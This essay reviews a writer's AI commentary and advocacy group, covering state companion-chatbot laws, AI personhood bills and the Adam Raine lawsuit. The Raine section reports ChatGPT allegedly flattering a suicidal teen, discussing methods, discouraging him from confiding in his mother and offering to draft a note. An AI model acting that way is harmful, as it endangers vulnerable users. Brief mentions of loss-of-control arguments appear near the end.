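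New York's chatbot bill changed a lot on the way to becoming law. The New York State Senate's *Senator Kristen Gonzalez's Leading Chatbot Liabilities Legislation Included in 25-26 State Budget* presents the budget measure as a success for the bill in the guide. But the measure only required companies to tell users that the chatbot wasn't human and to refer suicidal users to a hotline, according to the public broadcaster WSKG (2025). New York legislators passed a much tougher bill in June 2026. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026) reports a unanimous vote in the Assembly. The bill would prohibit chatbots from flattering users under 18, claiming a relationship with them or suggesting that the AI is human, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild. Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of the year to sign it.

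*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the companion chatbot laws that twelve states had by September 2026. All twelve require companies to disclose that users are talking to an AI, and to have a procedure for detecting suicidal users and directing them to help. Ten also require extra protection for minors, typically against sexual content, emotional manipulation and features that keep them chatting. Connecticut's law comes closest to Minnesota's proposed ban. It bars a company from offering minors a companion chatbot if the company could reasonably foresee that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions. California has since gone further with a law limiting children's chatbot sessions, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026).

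The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, examined the same five states and came to a different conclusion. ITIF's *AI Companions Risk Over-Regulation with State Legislation* supports some regulation, including clear disclosure, limits on gambling-like rewards, and a role for licensed professionals in designing mental health chatbots. It objects mainly to the approaches of Minnesota and North Carolina. It argues that a ban would deprive young people of tutoring and emotional support, and that children could evade it with a parent's identification or software that hides their location. It also argues that a "duty of loyalty" is so vague that companies afraid of being sued might restrict the product for everyone.

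ITIF was right to worry about vagueness. Colorado's law requires "reasonable measures" to stop a chatbot from simulating emotional dependence with a minor, and the state's attorney general has had to propose rules explaining what that means. Tobey and colleagues expect those rules to influence other states because no other state has published similar guidance. ITIF also objected to bans, and so far neither of the two bills it criticized most has become law.

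ITIF's broader advice is less convincing. It says lawmakers should understand the benefits of companion chatbots before they address the harms, but most of the benefits it lists are only potential, and it admits that children are especially likely to form unhealthy attachments to chatbots. Lawmakers can study the benefits and require a suicide-prevention procedure at the same time.

The coalition's guide mentions no benefits. It also gets both California sponsors' names wrong and ends with a bad argument. Technology companies were spending millions on lobbying against state laws, and the coalition took this as "a sure sign" that the laws protect children. But companies would lobby against an expensive law whether or not it protected anyone.

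### Reporting on bills the coalition backs

The coalition is usually open about taking sides. It headlined one *Legislative update* (2025) "11 TCAI-backed bills moving in 6 states right now" and wrote of a Texas bill, "We're backing it." The update also reports that Jaisimha testified for two bills in Washington State and a colleague testified on one in New Mexico.

The Transparency Coalition's factual reporting seems reliable where it can be checked against someone else's records. In April 2025 the coalition announced that its experts had testified to three California Senate committees in one day. Digital Democracy's *The Transparency Coalition.AI (TCAI)*, part of a public database on the California legislature, lists testimony on three Senate bills for April 22. The coalition also tells readers when its bills change or fail. It told them that Texas legislators had "dramatically revised"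 the bill it was backing, and it published a new guide.

The bias is easier to see in how the coalition explains its defeats. When a training-data bill failed in Washington State, the coalition blamed the "tech lobby and a tight budget" in its headline but mentioned only the budget in the summary below. When Virginia's governor vetoed an AI bill, it pointed to a "massive lobbying push" by technology companies and investors. Lobbying may well have mattered, but many legislators had doubts too: the more sweeping of Virginia's two surviving AI bills had passed the House of Delegates by only 51 votes to 47.

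This problem differs from the one at Leafly, which depended on advertising from the businesses it covered. The coalition is openly seeking laws rather than customers. Its site is useful for learning what a bill would do and how far it has progressed, but not for finding the best argument against it.

The mixture is hardest to notice in the reference material. The coalition describes its *Learn* library as a resource for legislators and journalists that explains AI in "accurate and non-technical language". Barcott's two explainers there are the neutrally titled "Data Privacy in the Age of AI" and "Why 'Opt-in' Consent Is the Best Option". Opt-in consent is one of the main things the coalition asks legislators to require.

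## What does he himself say about AI?

Barcott started *The AI Humanist* on August 31, 2025, as a place for opinions that didn't belong on the coalition's site. In the first issue, he compares this to chairing a youth hockey league, when he had a lot of opinions about hockey but the league's website was no place for them. The newsletter carries a notice that its opinions are his alone, not the coalition's. Still, many of his topics come from his research for the coalition, and he has asked his readers to support it.

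Barcott thinks AI "will not pass", and he compares it to the steam engine and Marconi's radio. He thinks people can make AI serve them only if they understand it. He describes himself as neither a technologist nor a Luddite. He uses AI tools for research because he finds it hard to explain policy on a technology he has never tried, but he says he doesn't write with them.

### Training data and better chatbots

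In the fall of 2025, a Facebook friend asked Barcott about the portrait at the end of his newsletter, which he had made with OpenAI's Sora. The friend asked whether it mattered to him that the tool drew on three centuries of illustration and that nobody had paid the artists. "Yes. It troubles me greatly," Barcott answered in *Is ethical AI possible?*, an October 3 post in *The AI Humanist* (2025).

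Three of Barcott's books were in Books3, a huge collection of pirated books that companies used to train AI models. He writes that AI is stealing his past work and using it to destroy his future work. But he also writes that he can't just "curse AI and walk away". He warns that people who refuse to learn about AI will fall for deepfakes, miss promotions and be the first to lose their jobs. He says those who have time can sue AI companies or work for new laws. Everyone else can at least pick a better chatbot, and he recommends two.

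His "gold standard" is OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a research nonprofit in Seattle. He likes its openness most. Ai2 publishes OLMo's training data, and a tool called OLMoTrace lets users compare an answer with that data. He also writes that Ai2 vets its sources to respect copyright, filters out harmful material, and assesses a model's likely effects before releasing it.

Barcott's praise for OLMo's openness is fair, but his copyright claim is much too generous. Ai2's description of the data shows that OLMo 2, the version he recommends, learned mostly from Common Crawl, a vast collection of copied web pages. Most web pages are under copyright, and filtering them for quality isn't the same as getting permission, so OLMo doesn't meet the opt-in standard that the Transparency Coalition's founders wanted. Its advantage is that authors can check whether the data includes their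 work. OLMoTrace is also more limited than Barcott suggests. It finds passages in the training data that exactly match the model's wording, which doesn't show where the model got an idea.

He also claims that OLMo 2 "does everything ChatGPT does", which wasn't true even in October 2025. When Ai2 released the model that March, it claimed only that OLMo 2 beat GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, two of OpenAI's older or smaller models, on a set of academic tests. Barcott concedes a few lines later that OLMo has no app and lacks information about recent events. His complaint that the model needed an update was soon outdated, because Ai2 released a successor, Olmo 3, in November 2025.

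The post's most questionable advice is that OLMo is a safe homework helper for children. Four weeks earlier, Barcott had written about a teenager who started using ChatGPT for homework and later killed himself. In that essay, he faulted OpenAI for testing its model with single questions instead of long conversations. In the post, he gives no evidence that Ai2 tested OLMo any differently.

Barcott calls Claude, made by Anthropic, his "silver standard". He considers Anthropic the best of the for-profit developers: "They're trying to do the right thing. They don't always succeed." He gives three reasons. Anthropic held back an early version of Claude in 2022 for more safety testing, until OpenAI's release of ChatGPT pushed it to release its own model. It trains Claude to follow a written set of principles, drawn partly from the UN's declaration on human rights. And because it markets itself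 as ethical, its executives have a business reason to behave well.

He puts Claude second because Anthropic, like its competitors, trained it on "stolen data". He credits the company with being the first to settle a copyright case, at about $3,000 per book, and he thinks this sets a market price for using books as training data. It probably doesn't, because the judge in the case, William Alsup, had ruled in June 2025 that training on books was fair use, meaning that it needed no permission. The settlement paid for the remaining issue, Anthropic's downloading of pirated copies. Under Alsup's reasoning, a company that bought a book and scanned it could train on it without paying the author anything more. According to the same ruling, an Anthropic co-founder had downloaded Books3, a collection that includes Barcott's books. Barcott later flew to California to hear from Alsup and wrote about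 it in February 2026 under a headline about "the limits of AI copyright claims", so his view may have changed.

He writes only a few lines about each of the other chatbots. He calls ChatGPT "unsafe at any speed" and Grok "the worst of the worst". He describes Google's Gemini as "not completely evil" and credits it for adding a button that shows sources. He also advises readers to turn off the setting that lets a company train on their conversations, since users of free chatbots give the company valuable data.

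This is consumer advice, and most of it is opinion. Barcott ran no tests, and he judges several products by what he thinks of the executives behind them. He also doesn't fully follow his own advice. He tells readers to stop "lining Sam Altman's pockets" with their data, but the portrait from Altman's company was still in the newsletter in 2026.

### Emily Bender and the limits of resistance

The most popular post in Barcott's newsletter, *The AI Humanist*, is *Five ways to resist AI*, his report on a lecture by Emily Bender that he attended in February 2026. He published it that week. Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, rejects much more of AI than Barcott does and calls chatbots "text extrusion machines".

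Bender objects most to describing the brain as a computer and then the computer as a brain. She thinks this makes people seem simpler, and machines wiser, than they are. In her slides, Bender (2026) gives the example of Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google researcher who compared language models to deafblind people to suggest that a mind can form concepts without all the senses. Bender answers that he can't show that the models have inner lives, and that the comparison demeans deafblind people by likening them to something that isn't human. Barcott adds that technologists who rank pattern-matching above everything else the brain does remind him of dentists, who can't believe that anyone has more important things to do than floss.

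He lists her five proposals:

1. Be a skeptical consumer, and make companies explain why a new AI product is necessary.
2. Call out the environmental damage, data theft and exploited labor behind AI.
3. Don't treat computer science as the only expertise that matters.
4. Don't assume that AI's success in one field will carry over to every other.
5. Ask why. "Because it's the future" is not an answer.

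Barcott is grateful for all this but follows her only in part. He points out that Bender has tenure, while most people have to do what their boss says. He wishes he could ignore AI, but he has "to make a living in 2026", and as a writer he doesn't want to shut himself off from such a large change.

He introduces these reasons by suggesting that Bender may not be entirely correct, but they show that resisting is harder for some people than for others, not that she is wrong about anything. Her five proposals also don't require anyone to give up AI. A person could use Claude every day and still ask why their company needs it in the payroll department. Barcott seems to disagree mainly with her general attitude, since he finds AI "one of the most compelling new things to understand".

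The fifth proposal is the hardest for him to accept, because part of his case for learning about AI is that it is here to stay. In December 2025 he had recommended a book by Ryan Calo, a law professor at the same university, who argues that technology looks inevitable but depends on whether people adopt it. Barcott probably means that AI will continue to exist but people can still decide where to use it and under what rules, which would make the two views compatible. Still, his warnings about lost promotions sound a lot like the marketing that Bender was attacking.

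The fourth proposal has held up less well than the others, because AI has spread into difficult new fields since February 2026, including research mathematics, much faster than skeptics expected. The proposal is still a sensible rule for judging sales pitches, and success in genetics still doesn't guarantee success in teaching.

### AI personhood

Barcott's post on Bender also contains his clearest statement about machine consciousness. He writes that Anthropic had just "stirred the pot with hysteria over the purported sentience of Claude. (It's not.)" He offers no argument for that denial. Bender's lecture partly supports him by giving reasons to distrust comparisons between language models and people, but a weak case for Claude's sentience doesn't prove that Claude isn't sentient. Barcott may well be right, but he is more certain than the evidence allows. Anthropic itself calls its model's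 moral status "deeply uncertain", according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

Sentience is a separate question from AI personhood, a legal status that would let an AI system hold rights or duties in its own name. Corporations have legal personhood, so they can own property and go to court, though nobody thinks they have feelings. A legislature could therefore grant or deny a machine personhood regardless of whether it has feelings.

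When Barcott launched the newsletter, he promised a post on the "coming battle" over personhood. He published it on January 20, 2026, as *Stopping AI personhood before it starts*. In the subtitle, he asks whether state bills denying personhood to AI are really necessary and answers, "Well..." The title and that answer suggest he leans toward yes.

The bills were spreading quickly. The Regulatory Review counted at least nine states that had introduced or passed one by June 2026. Idaho was the first to pass one, in 2022, followed by North Dakota and Utah. Oklahoma's House approved its bill by 94 votes to 2. In Barcott's own state of Washington, *House Bill 2029* would stop any government body from recognizing AI as a legal person. It would do the same for bodies of water, plants, nonhuman animals, the weather and astronomical objects.

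That odd list reflects the bills' origins. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* explains that the bills of 2022 to 2024 were mainly a reaction to the "rights of nature" movement, which wants the law to treat rivers and other natural objects as persons. Lawmakers began to focus on AI in 2025. Many of the bills share nearly identical wording, and they have met almost no organized opposition.

The case against the bills is that they come too early. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* notes that some of them declare that AI cannot be conscious, which is a scientific and philosophical question that lawmakers can't settle by voting. Others deny AI legal personhood, which could have both drawbacks and benefits, and the post advises against any lasting decision for now. It lists religious belief, human accountability and child safety as the main motives for the bills, and finds the link to child safety especially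 weak. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* adds that some experts, including Jeff Sebo and Robert Long, think AI might already be conscious or become so. If it is, the law might one day have to protect it.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against the dangers of advanced AI, argues for a ban in *Should AIs be people too*. The institute mainly worries that companies would use AI persons to escape blame. A firm could set up an AI entity, have it take risks the firm wouldn't take itself, and let it fail when something went wrong. An army might blame war crimes on its weapons. The institute also points out that AI systems, unlike rivers, can be copied, and that a company that could create thousands of legal persons in an afternoon would be very hard to hold to account.

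The institute doesn't rely on Barcott's claim that AI isn't sentient. Its Pro-Human AI Declaration opposes legal personhood for AI and says nobody should design AI systems that deserve it. As *The Future of Life Institute Endorses Avoiding the Creation of Digital Minds* points out, the second part makes sense only if a machine could deserve personhood.

Concern about liability is the best reason to ban AI personhood, but lawmakers can also address it directly, as California did when it stopped defendants from blaming the AI. A simple ban on personhood still seems fairly harmless. A later legislature can repeal it, although The Regulatory Review complains that such laws close the question permanently. Declaring that AI cannot be conscious is harder to defend, because it could discourage people from looking for evidence and does nothing more to keep companies responsible.

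### The death of Adam Raine

Barcott's longest and most serious post in *The AI Humanist* is *How ChatGPT turned into a teen's suicide machine*, published on September 6, 2025. It is about Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in August. Barcott read the whole complaint, about 40 pages, and used it to explain what had happened and why.

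Raine began using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024. By winter he was telling it about his loneliness and anxiety, and then about thoughts of suicide. Tuquero (2025), writing for PolitiFact, quotes a message from March: "You're my only friend, to be honest." According to the complaint, the chatbot occasionally mentioned crisis services but also discussed methods with him, discouraged him from confiding in his mother and offered to help with a suicide note. OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of the messages for self-harm, but nothing stopped the conversations.

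Barcott blames the AI companies' business model. He argues that the companies believe users will settle on one chatbot and stay with it, so each wants its product to form a bond with them. Long conversations also produce more data and more chances to show advertising. A chatbot built for this will praise its users, remember personal details and end its answers with another offer of help. He compares it to a golden retriever that keeps dropping a tennis ball at your feet. Raine's parents make the same connection in their complaint. Fortune (2025) reports that they blame the model's humanlike manner and its tendency to flatter, which they call "deliberate design choices".

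He then traces those choices to a fight at the top of OpenAI. The board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and took him back within days. Barcott describes this as a defeat for the people at the company who cared about safety. The following spring, Altman moved up the launch of GPT-4o to get ahead of Google, and the company squeezed months of safety testing into a week. It tested the model's responses to single messages, although it had designed it for long conversations. Barcott ends with Altman's remark, made on the day Raine died, that OpenAI learns to build safe systems by releasing them and getting feedback "while the stakes are relatively low".

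The point about testing is the strongest in the essay, but Barcott leaves out an admission that would have strengthened it. When the lawsuit became public, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could become less reliable in long ones, which is very close to what the family's lawyers were alleging.

OpenAI answered the complaint in court in November 2025, after the essay appeared. It denied causing Raine's death and blamed his "misuse" of the product. It said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it, and that he had broken its terms of use by getting around its safeguards. Much of this is compatible with the complaint. Barcott himself reports that the chatbot referred Raine to crisis services and that Raine told it he had been suicidal since he was about 11. The main dispute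 is whether a company that can see a teenager is in this much danger must do more than keep referring him to crisis services.

The story about the boardroom is weaker. Barcott writes that the power struggle "led to the death of Adam Raine" as if this were established, but it is one side's theory, and he says only at the end that he relied largely on research by the family's lawyers. Nobody can know whether a few more months of testing would have found the problem, especially if OpenAI had kept testing single messages. He also gets some details wrong. He places Raine in Northern California, while Tuquero places him in Southern California. He writes that every board member who voted to fire Altman was forced out, but Adam D'Angelo kept his seat.

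The essay contains much less original reporting than his Clean Air Act article because it relies on a legal complaint and published accounts. It explains the complaint very clearly and appeared less than two weeks after the lawsuit. But readers would have needed other sources to find out whether the allegations were true.

### Extinction and loss of control

Barcott seems never to have published a view on whether AI could escape human control or kill everyone. He comes closest in *AI and the war of analogy*, a post of November 28, 2025, in *The AI Humanist*. It draws on a book by Douglas Hofstadter and Emmanuel Sander, who argue that people understand anything new by comparing it to something they already know. Barcott applies this to the debate over AI, in which Altman offers a glorious future, while Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares predict disaster in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*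 (2025). He asks whether AI is the polio vaccine or "a nuclear weapon with malevolent sentience", but doesn't choose between them.

He gives one example for each side. Famous investors once expected the Segway scooter to change the world, and it didn't. In 2002, people who compared the coming Iraq War to Vietnam were ridiculed, but they were right. Both examples show that analogies can mislead, but neither helps a reader decide whether Yudkowsky and Soares are correct.

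He also describes their argument inaccurately. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers can't reliably control what goals an AI ends up with, and that a system much more intelligent than people could destroy them while pursuing almost any goal. They don't think AI has to be malevolent or sentient to be dangerous, so Barcott's view that Claude isn't sentient doesn't answer their argument.

In the same post he asks whether a machine really learns or is "merely copying and carrying out a pattern-recognition program". He suspects that Altman and others chose the word "learning" to make AI sound human, though computer scientists have talked about machine learning since the 1950s. His suspicion makes sense, because his books were in Books3 and companies defend training by comparing it to a person reading. But later evidence contradicts the suggestion that AI merely copies. By late 2026, AI systems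 had proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades, so they had no existing proofs to copy.

Two weeks after the post on analogies, Barcott published a list in *The AI Humanist* of the books that had most influenced his thinking about AI that year. He called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* thought-provoking but left it off the list. The five books he chose are about ethics, technology law, copyright, privacy and analogy. His favorite was Webb Keane's *Animals Robots Gods*, an anthropologist's study of how people treat beings that are almost human.

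His later headlines show the same interests. Between January and June 2026 he wrote about health chatbots, camera glasses, televisions that collect viewing data, AI-written books, Pope Leo XIV's encyclical and Google's new search engine, according to the list of posts in *The AI Humanist*. No headline on the list mentions extinction or loss of control. The closest is from February 26, when he called Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's demand that Anthropic drop its safeguards "terrifying".

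The Raine essay illustrates his approach to safety. He cites the resignations of Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike from OpenAI in May 2024 as evidence that the company had neglected the safety of its chatbot. Leike did complain that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". But the team they led was working on a different problem, how people could control future AI systems much smarter than themselves. Barcott calls it the "long-range safety team" and doesn't explain what it was for.
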